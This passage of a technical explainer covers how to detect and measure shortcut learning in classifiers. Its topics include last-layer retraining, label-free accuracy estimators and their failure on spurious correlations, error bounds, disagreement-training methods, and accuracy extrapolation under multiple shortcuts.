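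| Held-out data, not balanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Held-out data, class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Held-out data, group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On average, retraining with balanced classes achieved 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for unbalanced data. But the Waterbirds result is misleading because the held-out data came from the standard, evenly split validation set, where balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA and MNLI, where it doesn't, retraining with balanced classes did much worse than retraining with balanced groups.

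More surprisingly, class-balanced retraining also seemed to help when the held-out data were as biased as the training data. LaBonte and colleagues trained networks on 95% of the data and retrained the last layer on the remaining 5%, with balanced classes in both stages. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17% compared with training on all the data. If retraining itself caused the gain, an improvement after retraining would be weak evidence of shortcut learning.

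Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that training squeezes each class's features together around a point dominated by the larger groups, and that fresh data avoid this. But the features did not collapse this way within the usual amount of training. They then varied the ratio of the smaller groups to the larger ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant.

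Retraining generally beat ordinary training on all the data only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, and it did harm when the balance was worse. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining correlated above 0.9 with the worst-group accuracy of a whole network trained on data with the same group balance. The researchers attribute most of the earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments to weak original networks. Those networks were trained on classes balanced by repeatedly sampling the smaller class, which can itself lower worst-group accuracy on these datasets.

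A gain from retraining on class-balanced data may only show that the first round of training handled the classes badly, and no gain may mean that the held-out data contain the same shortcut. To use retraining as a probe, a developer can make two copies of the classifier and train a new last layer for each, one on half of the group-balanced set and the other on an ordinary sample of the same size and class proportions. The developer then tests both copies on the unused half of the balanced set, using only class labels.

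Suppose the original classifier scores 82% on that half, the copy retrained on balanced data scores 93%, and the copy retrained on ordinary data scores 82%. Fresh data and class balance can't explain the 11-point difference between the copies, since both copies have them. The difference suggests the network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. If both copies score about 82%, the conflicting birds may be hard to recognise, the network may never have learned the right features, or the balanced half may be too small.

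Size is a limitation, since retraining on 25 images per group made one of the skin classifiers described earlier worse. But LaBonte and colleagues used a group-balanced set with only 92 images per group for CelebA. When they varied the share of worst-group examples while keeping the total constant, the first quarter of those examples produced on average 67% of the improvement over ordinary training without balanced classes.

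Even a large gain doesn't mean that the new classifier has stopped using the shortcut. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) analyses a simple linear network whose input contains a core feature and a shortcut. In this network, retraining the last layer leaves the weight on the shortcut unchanged and moves the weight on the core feature closer to its ideal value. The core feature then outweighs the shortcut more often, so accuracy on conflicting examples improves. But changing the background would still shift the output as much as before, and the classifier could still fail on images where the bird is hard to see.

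## Estimating accuracy with neither class nor group labels

A balanced set may come with neither class labels nor attribute values, for example when a supplier guarantees four equal groups but can't share any records. The developer can then only run the classifier on the inputs and study its outputs. The developer usually also has an ordinary validation set with class labels, which shows how accurate the classifier is on data like the training data, but still has to estimate how much lower its accuracy is on the balanced set.

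Researchers have developed many estimators for this problem, mostly for blurred images, new cameras or new data sources. They work well on some of these changes but badly on shortcuts.

### Signals in the raw predictions

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and its *confidence* is the largest of these. If confidence falls on new data, accuracy has probably fallen too. The simplest estimator, *difference of confidences* (DoC), assumes that the two fall by the same amount:

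estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean confidence on validation data − mean confidence on new data).

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts unconfident predictions instead of averaging confidence:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled validation data.
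2. Find the threshold at which the share of validation examples with lower confidence equals that error rate.
3. Apply the same threshold to the unlabelled set. The share of examples above it is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 1,000 validation images wrong, and exactly 40 of its 1,000 predictions have confidence below 0.71. If 30 of 200 unlabelled images also fall below 0.71, ATC estimates the accuracy on those 200 images as 85%. ATC assumes that the number of predictions below the threshold still equals the number of errors when the data change, but the predictions below the threshold need not be the wrong ones. A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities.

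Two other signals come from comparing predictions. *Neighbourhood invariance* measures how often a prediction stays the same after small random changes to the input, such as a different crop. *Agreement* measures how often two models give the same answer. In the simplest version, the developer trains the same network twice with different random seeds and uses the rate of disagreement as the estimated error.

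Garg and colleagues compared several estimators by their average distance from the true accuracy, in percentage points. The table shows their results after rescaling each network's confidence to match its accuracy more closely on validation data. The ATC results use negative entropy.

| Change in the data | DoC | Disagreement of two seeds | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
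| Online comments (CivilComments) | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, with subtypes absent from training | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, but on the unfamiliar subtypes even its estimate is off by more than 11 points.

A more elaborate method uses agreement among many models. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the accuracy of many networks on new data against their accuracy on familiar data. On many benchmarks, the points lie close to a straight line on a probit scale, which converts a share into a position on the bell curve. When they do, agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, lies on almost the same line. Since agreement needs no labels, a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to convert validation accuracy into an estimate of accuracy on the new data. For CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected set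 of small photographs, the published agreement line gives an estimate of 88.6% for a network with 95% validation accuracy, while the line for true accuracy gives 87.9%.

Developers can partly check whether this method is reliable by plotting agreement. When accuracy did not follow a line, agreement didn't either, so a scattered plot is a reason not to trust the estimate. The match between the two lines has been observed in neural networks but isn't guaranteed. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proved that, in a simplified theoretical model, the lines can have the same slope but different intercepts, which would bias the estimates.

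The last signal is the mix of predicted classes. Networks often overpredict a few classes on unfamiliar data, so Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, look for predictions that are both confident and evenly spread over the classes. Their preferred score combines the two. It arranges the predicted probabilities in a matrix *P* with one row for each of *n* inputs and one column for each of *k* classes, and computes

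‖*P*‖∗ / √(min(*n*, *k*) × *n*),

where the *nuclear norm* ‖*P*‖∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when every prediction is certain and every class is equally common among the predictions. They report that it remains reliable when the true classes are moderately unequal, but that scores of this kind can struggle when the imbalance is severe.

### Two lower bounds on error

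All these estimators depend on assumptions about how the data changed. Two weaker statements hold for any classifier and any data, and both have short proofs.

The first needs the true class proportions, which the supplier of a balanced set can guarantee. Take any collection of classes *S*. The classifier can predict a class in *S* more often than such classes occur only by predicting *S* for some examples outside it, and each of those predictions is an error. So

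P(pred in *S*) − P(*y* in *S*) ≤ P(pred in *S* and *y* not in *S*) ≤ error.

The left side is largest when *S* contains exactly the classes that the classifier overpredicts. It then equals the *total variation distance* between the predicted and true proportions, which gives

error ≥ ½ Σ |P(pred = *k*) − P(*y* = *k*)|,

with the sum running over all classes *k*. With two classes, the bound is simply the difference between the predicted and true share of class 1.

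In the worked example, the classifier labels 47.25% of the group-balanced images as waterbirds, while the true share is 50%. Its error is therefore at least 2.75%. The actual error is 18.25%, since 10.5% of all images are waterbirds it labels as landbirds and 7.75% are landbirds it labels as waterbirds. The bound is much lower than the actual error because most of these mistakes cancel out in the total share labeled as waterbirds. If the developer knew the background of each image, applying the same argument to each background separately would give a bound of 16.75%, half the prediction gap.

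The second bound compares two models, *f* and *g*. As with the flips described earlier, two different answers for the same input can't both be right. Averaging over all inputs gives

error of *f* + error of *g* ≥ rate of disagreement.

If two models disagree on 30% of the inputs, at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more.

With two classes, the relation can be made exact. When the models disagree, exactly one is wrong, and when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

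error of *f* + error of *g* = disagreement + 2 × P(both wrong).

The bound leaves out the last term, the shared errors, which can be large when both networks have learned the same shortcut.

Both bounds apply to the examples tested, and sampling error weakens any conclusion about other data. With 200 independent inputs and two equally common classes, the share of inputs predicted to be class 1 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Chance could easily produce the example's 2.75-point difference, and only a difference of about 7 points or more would be convincing.

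### A pure shortcut classifier passes every check

Suppose a bird classifier looks only at the background. In its training and validation data, half the images have water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird 95% of the time. The classifier always gives the class that matches the background a probability of about 95%, with tiny variations unrelated to the bird. Two copies trained with different seeds learn the same rule.

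| Signal | Ordinary validation set | Group-balanced set | What it suggests about the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 95% | 95% | Accuracy is 95% |
| Share below the ATC threshold | 5% | 5% | Accuracy is 95% |
| Predictions unchanged by small crops | nearly all | nearly all | Accuracy is high |
| Disagreement between seeds | 0% | 0% | Accuracy is 100%; lower bound on error is zero |
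| Predicted share of waterbirds | 50% | 50% | Lower bound on error is zero |
| Nuclear-norm score | 0.95 | 0.95 | Accuracy is high |
| **True accuracy** | **95%** | **50%** | |

The classifier's output depends only on the background, and both sets have the same share of water backgrounds, so the distribution of outputs is the same for both. Any estimator that uses only these outputs must therefore give both sets the same accuracy estimate. Collecting more unlabelled images wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise measurement of the same misleading outputs.

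The scores can also rank a good classifier below this one. A classifier that classifies every bird correctly, but always with 90% confidence, has a nuclear-norm score of 0.90 on the balanced set, even though it is twice as accurate as the classifier with the higher score.

A large disagreement or a skewed mix of predicted classes therefore proves that there are errors, but a bound of zero doesn't show that a model is accurate, because its accuracy could still be 50% or less.

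### When confidence does follow the shortcut

Most real classifiers use both the core feature and the shortcut. When the two conflict, they push the output in opposite directions, which may lower confidence. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple model in which this effect is strong enough for ATC to estimate accuracy exactly.

In their model, a linear classifier's score is the sum of a core feature, which always favours the right class but varies in strength, and a shortcut of fixed strength. If the core feature contributes between 0.2 and 2.2 towards the right class, with all values equally likely, and the shortcut adds 0.7 when aligned and subtracts 0.7 when conflicting, then aligned examples score from 0.9 to 2.9 and are all classified correctly. Conflicting examples score from −0.5 to 1.5, and the quarter of them that score below zero are misclassified.

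Confidence depends on a score's distance from zero. A quarter of the conflicting examples have scores between −0.25 and 0.25, and no aligned example does. With a threshold at 0.25, the share of unconfident predictions equals the error rate for any mix of aligned and conflicting examples. Both are 1.25% when 95% of the data is aligned and 12.5% on a group-balanced set. A developer who set the threshold on ordinary validation data would estimate the balanced accuracy correctly, without knowing that a shortcut exists.

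The theorem requires the classifier to give the core feature some positive weight, which rules out the background-only classifier. It also requires the core feature to keep the same range of strengths. If the birds in the new set are harder to see, for example, the core feature might contribute only 0.2 to 0.5. The classifier would then misclassify every conflicting example, with scores between −0.5 and −0.2, but only one in six would fall within the threshold. On a balanced set, ATC would estimate about 92% accuracy, while the true figure would be 50%.

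The estimate can also be imprecise. In the original example, 1,000 ordinary validation images would contain only about 12 errors, and the threshold depends on roughly that many examples. A developer who can calibrate only on the ordinary validation set should not trust ATC's estimate to within a few points, even if the unlabelled set is large.

### How the estimators perform in a large comparison

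In October 2025, Yu, Li and colleagues published *ODP-Bench*, which tests ten estimators on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by an estimator's score and by true accuracy, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The first column of results below is their average over all ten estimators. The second averages their figures for only the five they judged usable on test sets containing a single class: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, agreement, and a confidence score called MaNo.

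| Test data | What changes | All ten | Five estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption, such as noise | 0.746 | 0.90 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.705 | 0.88 |
| PACS | Style, such as photograph or sketch | 0.553 | 0.72 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land only | 0.059 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.042 | 0.28 |
| CheXpert | Ill women only | −0.248 | −0.50 |

The three datasets with shortcuts have the lowest averages of all 29. Nine of the ten estimators work well on NICO++, even though its backgrounds also change. Yu and colleagues suggest that the new backgrounds mostly change how the images look without changing how they relate to the classes. They attribute the failure on CelebA to overconfidence, because networks that associate blond hair with women tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond.

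However, the shortcut test sets are unbalanced, since each contains only the group on which models usually do worst, and therefore only one class. This unfairly disadvantages some estimators. If every test image shows a waterbird, accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies as waterbirds. A perfect model makes the same prediction every time, so a score that rewards an even spread of predicted classes penalises it.

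Two of the ten estimators, COT and COTT, compare the mix of predictions with the mix of classes in the validation data. On Waterbirds their correlations were −0.96 and −0.88, so they ranked the models nearly in reverse order. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods assume the class mix changes little. Another estimator, MDE, has a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets, so it lowers the average on most of them. These three methods account for much of the poor overall average on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the five-estimator column is a fairer comparison.

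To check whether the single-class tests caused the failure, Yu and colleagues ran the same five estimators on PACS one class at a time. PACS contains objects and animals in four styles, and style is not strongly tied to class. The average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, about the same as on the whole dataset. Testing on one class therefore doesn't by itself make these estimators fail, which supports the view that the shortcut is responsible. The control is imperfect because PACS has seven classes instead of two, and the researchers trained 120 models for it instead of 30.

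Individual estimators did well on some datasets. DoC's correlation was 0.825 on Waterbirds, but it fell to 0.369 on CelebA and −0.752 on CheXpert. The dispersion score was the most consistent across these datasets, with correlations of 0.475, 0.602 and 0.782. It measures how well the predicted classes separate in the network's internal features, which may still contain information about the bird when the output doesn't depend on it. But on CivilComments, where the comments mention different demographic groups, its correlation was −0.850. A developer without labels cannot tell which of these cases applies.

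A rank correlation also does not measure how close the estimates are to the true accuracies. An estimator could rank 30 models perfectly and still overstate the accuracy of each by 40 points.

### Agreement on half-and-half test sets

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Accuracy on the Curve*, which did use mixed test sets. For each of six datasets, they trained 500 models on data dominated by one subpopulation, then tested them on data drawn half from that subpopulation and half from the rare one. Three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, had a spurious correlation. In the other three, the second subpopulation was rare but had the same mix of classes as the first.

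Agreement between models matched their accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation, but it was consistently higher than their accuracy when there was one. In that case, a developer who used agreement to estimate accuracy would overestimate it. Liang and colleagues explain that models relying on the same misleading feature make the same errors, which count as agreement, as in the two-model identity above.

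The relation between accuracy on the common and rare subpopulations was also curved, even on the probit scale, and in controlled experiments it became more curved as the researchers strengthened the correlation. In some ranges, models that did better on the common subpopulation did worse on the rare one. The linear relation that Baek and colleagues rely on therefore did not hold. Agreement was curved too, so someone who plotted enough models might notice that the method's assumption had failed, but someone with only two or three models could not.

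### Why no estimator can work for every change

Better estimators won't remove this problem entirely. Garg and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of the labelled source data and the new inputs does not determine a classifier's accuracy on those inputs. Determining accuracy for every possible classifier requires a further assumption that fixes the class probabilities of each new input. If two sets of class probabilities remain possible, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each.

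The earlier contrast between classifying birds and habitats shows why. If every training image has a matching background, both tasks have the same labelled training set and can produce the same background-only classifier. On four equal groups of unlabelled images, that classifier is 50% accurate for birds and 100% accurate for habitats, even though its inputs and outputs are the same for both tasks.

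If some training images have conflicting backgrounds, their labels determine what the task is. If the same image would also have the same class in both datasets, a developer could in principle estimate balanced accuracy by giving these images more weight, as in the earlier section on reweighting. But without attribute values, the developer must infer from the inputs which images need more weight. Garg and colleagues tested a baseline that sets the weights using the classifier's confidence. For the background-only classifier, confidence has the same distribution in both sets, so every weight would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 95%.

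The paper's example shows that the choice of assumption matters even when the source data are fully known. The new inputs have a different mix of two overlapping types. One can assume either that each input has kept its class probabilities, or that the classes have become more or less common while each class looks the same as before. Both assumptions fit the new inputs, but they generally give different error rates. The paper states that the rates differ for every classifier, but this claim is too strong and results from a sign error in the derivation. For instance, with two equally common source classes, a threshold midway between the two types has the same error under both assumptions. The general result still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

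Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give a case in which the right response to two changes is opposite, although the inputs look the same. They predict a number instead of a class. The outcome is the sum of a hidden cause, an observed cause and random noise. A third variable, *X*, does not affect the outcome but partly reflects the hidden cause:

outcome = hidden + observed + noise,

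*X* = hidden − observed + other noise.

Each term on the right starts with a variance of 1. *X* is useful because it carries information about the hidden cause. Suppose extra variation with a variance of 4 then enters either the hidden cause or *X* itself. The table gives the mean squared error of two predictors fitted before this change.

| Change | Variance of *X* | Error without *X* | Error with *X* |
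|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| More variation in the hidden cause | 7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| More variation in *X* alone | 7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Using *X* is much better after the first change, but ignoring it is better after the second. The observed cause and *X* have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no rule based on unlabelled inputs can always choose correctly. The same problem arises if the average of the hidden cause or of *X* shifts instead of the variance.

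Chest drains could create a similar ambiguity. If more scans in a new set show drains, more patients may have collapsed lungs, or the hospital may have begun to use drains for other conditions. If the scans do not show collapsed lungs clearly, they could look the same in either case, although a drain would be informative in the first and misleading in the second.

Zuo and Wang also show that unlabelled inputs are enough if changes that affect the outcome differently always affect the inputs differently too. A method can then learn from several labelled environments when to rely on *X*. These must include some environments in which *X* becomes unreliable, which a developer with a single biased dataset lacks.

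### Training a second model to disagree

Agreement between models fails as an estimate of accuracy because models trained in the same way tend to learn the same shortcut. Two methods from 2022 therefore train models that all fit the labelled training data but disagree on an unlabelled set. If this succeeds, at least two rules fit the training data, and the models' disagreements show where in the unlabelled set those rules predict different labels.

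D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, trains the models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second also learns from the training labels, but receives a penalty for each unlabelled input on which it agrees with the first. If the models give class 1 the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the penalty is

−log[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

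DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains several output layers on one shared network. It penalises *mutual information* between the layers' predictions instead of rewarding disagreement. Mutual information measures how much knowing one layer's prediction helps to predict another's. A further penalty keeps the mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, so that a layer can't become independent by always giving the same answer. The developer then chooses among the layers, for example by labelling a few inputs on which the layers disagree.

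The difference between the two penalties matters for a balanced set. The table compares a rule that uses only the bird with one that uses only the background. It assumes two classes of equal size. Mutual information is in nats, with a maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

| Aligned share of the unlabelled set | Disagreement between the two rules | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.49 |
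| 50% (group-balanced) | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.69 |

On a group-balanced set, the two rules are exactly independent, so the pair the developer hopes to find has the lowest possible DivDis penalty. D-BAT is better suited to a set containing only conflicting examples. On a balanced set, it also rewards the second model for disagreeing about waterbirds on water, where both rules should give the same answer. Fitting the training labels discourages this, since the training data contain many such images, but the two parts of the objective then conflict. On an ordinary unlabelled sample, neither penalty does much to make the models separate bird from background.

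The methods avoid the earlier failure by using information that the estimators ignore. They use the training labels to keep both rules plausible, and they rely on the developer having deliberately broken the correlation in the unlabelled set. The impossibility result still applies, so the procedure can show that two rules exist but not which one is right. Finding a second rule also doesn't prove that the original classifier uses the shortcut, because the original may have learned to recognise birds and the second model the background.

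A few class labels can settle this. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share *D* of the inputs, and the second model is right in a share *q* of those cases, then

accuracy of second − accuracy of first = *D*(2*q* − 1).

Suppose the models disagree on 45% of a balanced set. The developer labels 20 randomly chosen disputed images and finds that the second model is right on 18. The second model is then about 36 points more accurate on the whole set. Even 10 labels are useful, since if the second model were no better than the first, it would be right on at least nine of them only about 1% of the time. The developer may also be able to identify the shortcut from the disputed images, for instance if they all show birds on the wrong background.

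### Whether a small set is enough

Measuring disagreement takes few examples. If two finished models disagree on 50 of 100 new inputs, the 95% interval for their disagreement rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so at least one of them very probably has an error rate of 20% or more.

Training the models to disagree is harder with a small set, because a large network can memorise 200 images and give unusual answers for those images alone, without learning a second general rule. Freezing the network and training only a new last layer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a layer with 2,048 inputs can still fit almost any pattern of answers on 200 images. Disagreement on the images used for training is not evidence of a shortcut, so the developer should train on one part of the balanced set and measure disagreement on another.

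The ordinary validation set provides a further check. If both models are 96% accurate on it, the second bound implies that they disagree on at most 8% of its images. If they disagree on 45% of the unused balanced images, some difference between the two sets must be the cause. If the supplier drew both sets from the same sources and changed only the mix of groups, that cause is likely the conflicting examples. If the second model's validation accuracy is much lower than the first's, the second model has probably just learned to give wrong answers.

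The procedure also requires access to the training data and enough computing power to train new models, so an outside auditor who can only query a finished classifier can't use it. It works best when the shortcut predicts the training labels almost perfectly. If many training images conflict with the background, a background-only rule fits the labels poorly, and the training objective will push both models away from it. The second rule could also be another shortcut, such as a watermark the supplier did not know about.

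Failing to find a second rule also does not show that the classifier avoids shortcuts. The penalty may have been too weak, the unlabelled set may have been too small, or the frozen features may not have contained the core feature.

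## What the result says about a target that was never sampled

A balanced set measures a classifier's accuracy on the examples in that set. To predict the classifier's accuracy in use without a sample from the target distribution, a developer has to make assumptions about how the target differs from the available data. The most convenient assumption is that the target contains the same groups in different proportions.

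### The same groups in a new mix

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, write such a target as a mixture of fixed groups. Waterbirds on land look the same in the target as in the held-out set, and so do the other three groups. If *q*₉ is the share of the target that belongs to group *g*, and *A*₉ is the accuracy in that group, then

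target accuracy = Σ *q*₉*A*₉.

A weighted mean of group accuracies cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower limit on overall accuracy for every possible mix of the groups, which makes it useful when nobody knows what the mix will be.

In the worked example, the group accuracies are 98%, 60%, 70% and 99%. If 95% of the target is conflicting, and the two groups of each kind are equally common, its accuracy is

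0.05 × 98.5% + 0.95 × 65% ≈ 66.7%.

A developer who knows less about the mix can still calculate a range.

| What the developer knows about the target | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| It contains only these four groups | 60% to 99% |
| Half of its images show waterbirds | 65% to 98.5% |
| 95% of its images are conflicting | 61.9% to 71.45% |
| 95% are conflicting, and groups of each kind are equal in size | 66.7% |

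Choosing between two classifiers may require even less information about the target. The second classifier in the worked example had 96% accuracy in every group, so it scores 96% on any mix of them. If groups of the same kind are equally common, the first classifier does better only when more than about 92.5% of the target is aligned. A developer may be able to rule out a share that high without knowing the exact figure.

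The calculation uses the accuracy in each group, so it requires class labels and attribute values for the held-out examples. For the target, it needs only an estimate of each group's share, not labelled examples. The accuracy estimate becomes less precise as a few groups make up more of the target. With 50 held-out examples per group, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for a balanced target and 4.5 for the target with 95% conflicting images.

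The developer cannot calculate the target accuracy from the prediction gap alone. The gap in the example is 33.5 points, but a classifier with 83.5% accuracy on aligned groups and 50% on conflicting ones has the same gap and would score only 51.7% on this target. The gap gives the rate at which accuracy falls as the conflicting share rises, so the developer also needs the accuracy at one known share. As shown earlier, they can measure this on an ordinary set with class labels and a known share of conflicting examples, which again gives 66.7% for the target.

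### Different examples within a group

The formula fails if the kinds of examples within a group change. Waterbirds on land might be ducks in the held-out set and gulls in the target, and the classifier may be less accurate on gulls.

Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the smallest group in three datasets. In coloured digits, where colour is a shortcut, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Group DRO, which trains a network to minimise the worst group's loss, and for the researchers' extension of it.

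| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, changed group | Extension, original | Extension, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The CelebA result shows how far off a prediction could be. A developer who measured 89.3% in the worst group would expect at least that accuracy on any mix of the four groups, but accuracy could fall to about 60% on blond men with glasses. The two figures come from networks trained on different data, the second with fewer blond men, so the comparison is imperfect. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so few of them can have glasses, and the reported variation of 3.2 points between training runs doesn't include the uncertainty from a small test group.

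The small rise on Waterbirds came instead from label errors in the original data, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. These errors lowered the original score. With corrected labels, Group DRO reached 94.1% on the original data, compared with 91.7% on the seabirds. Wrong class labels in a small conflicting group can therefore hide a change in difficulty.

The extension allows each group to move a limited distance from its training examples. During training, it shifts the features just before the last layer in the direction that increases the loss, up to a radius of *ε*/√*n* for a group with *n* examples. A small group gets a larger radius because its few examples may represent it poorly. With the usual Waterbirds training counts, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

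A developer could use the same idea to test a finished classifier. With two classes and a linear last layer, a correct prediction stays correct under every shift of length *ε* if the example lies more than *ε* from the decision boundary. The share of such examples in each group gives a more cautious group accuracy. But without target samples, nobody can check what value of *ε* corresponds to the shift caused by a pair of glasses or a new camera.

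Knowing how common the new examples are gives a cruder limit on accuracy. Suppose that 20% of the target's waterbirds on land belong to species missing from the held-out set, and accuracy on the rest is still 60%. Accuracy in this group must then be between 48%, if the classifier gets all the new species wrong, and 68%, if it gets them all right. Overall accuracy on the target with 95% conflicting images would be between 61.0% and 70.5% instead of exactly 66.7%. These ranges can't be calculated without a limit on the share of new examples.

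### A second shortcut

Even if every group looks the same, the developer may have defined the groups too broadly. "Waterbirds on land" could include images with and without a watermark, and the share with a watermark may differ in the target data.

Each image in UrbanCars, a dataset by Li and colleagues, has a car in the centre, an object beside it and a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The objects and backgrounds are also either urban, such as a fire hydrant or an alley, or country, such as a cow or a field road. The object and the background each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch in only 0.25%.

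With ordinary training, average accuracy was 97.6% on the training mix. It fell by 15.3 points when only the background mismatched, by 11.2 points when only the object did, and by 69.2 points, to 28.4%, when both did.

Suppose a developer suspects that the background is a shortcut, but not the object, and builds a set balanced only for backgrounds. If 95% of the objects still match, these published figures imply an accuracy of about 98.6% with matching backgrounds and 79.6% with mismatched ones. The developer would conclude that accuracy could not fall below about 80% on any target, but it would be 28.4% on a target in which both features mismatch.

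In Alavi's simple model of this effect, each feature contributes to the classifier's score according to its *log-odds*, ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)], where *r* is the share of training examples in which the feature points to the right class. These contributions add up, as in the earlier watermark example, and features that point to the wrong class count negatively. Alavi proves that logistic regression learns this rule from unlimited data if the features are independent within each class.

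Suppose the core feature is right 95% of the time and each of two shortcuts is right 90% of the time. The log-odds are then 2.94 for the core feature and 2.20 for each shortcut. The next table includes only examples whose core feature is intact, meaning it points to the right class.

| What points to the wrong class | Score | Prediction | Share if only shortcut 1 is balanced | Share if both are balanced |
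|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 7.34 | right | 45% | 25% |
| Shortcut 1 | 2.94 | right | 45% | 25% |
| Shortcut 2 | 2.94 | right | 5% | 25% |
| Both shortcuts | −1.45 | wrong | 5% | 25% |

Balancing only shortcut 1 in the held-out set gives an accuracy of 95%, but accuracy is 0% in a target where both shortcuts are reversed. The measured reliance on shortcut 1 also depends on whether shortcut 2 is balanced. When shortcut 2 keeps its training frequency, accuracy is 100% if shortcut 1 is aligned and 90% if it conflicts, a difference of 10 points. When both are balanced, the difference for the same classifier is 50 points.

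Real networks can follow the additive pattern closely. In Alavi's experiment with cats, dogs and four planted shortcuts, the effects of reversing each shortcut alone predicted accuracy on combinations of reversed shortcuts almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). A developer who can edit several known shortcuts may therefore be able to estimate accuracy on combinations that are missing from the held-out set. This works only for known shortcuts. PEEL's certificate doesn't cover combinations.

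### Fixing one shortcut and exposing another

A developer who finds a shortcut will usually try to remove it and then test again. Li and colleagues found that trying to remove one shortcut often made models lose more accuracy to the other, and named this the *Whac-a-Mole* effect. The accuracies below come from adding their published differences to each method's average accuracy. Subsampling here equalises only the groups defined by the available labels.

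| Training | Attribute labels used | Only background mismatches | Only object mismatches | Both mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Subsampling | background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Group DRO | object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling | object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group DRO | both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

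Li and colleagues interpret the losses as greater reliance on the uncorrected shortcut, but Alavi's model offers another explanation. When a network stops using the background, a matching background can no longer outweigh a misleading object, so accuracy on cars with the wrong object falls even if the network gives the object the same weight as before.

The figures mostly fit this second explanation. If half of the backgrounds match, accuracy on cars with a mismatched object is the mean of the last two columns, which is 57.4% for ordinary training, 54.3% for Group DRO with background labels and 56.5% for subsampling with background labels. The correction barely changed how often a misleading object led to an error, but it spread those errors more evenly over the two kinds of background. Subsampling with object labels is a clear exception. By the same calculation, it reduced accuracy on cars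 with a mismatched background from 55.4% to 31.8%, so that network probably came to rely more on the background.

In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut that pointed to the right class lowers a group's score by that shortcut's log-odds. The group's predictions become wrong if its score was positive but no larger than this amount. In one of Alavi's examples, a core feature is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. When only the second shortcut points to the wrong class, the score is about 2.7 and the prediction is right. After training removes the first shortcut, the score is about −0.2 and the prediction is wrong. The lowest score over all groups rises from −4.0 to −1.0. Removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, but it can lower accuracy in particular groups.

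The classifier can rely on some shortcuts and still get every example with an intact core feature right, if the core feature's log-odds exceed the summed log-odds of those shortcuts. In the earlier example, the core feature had log-odds of 2.94 and the two shortcuts had 2.20 each, so removing either shortcut would be enough.

Alavi found the same trade-off in the bird photographs with a planted watermark described earlier:

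| Shortcuts removed in training | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
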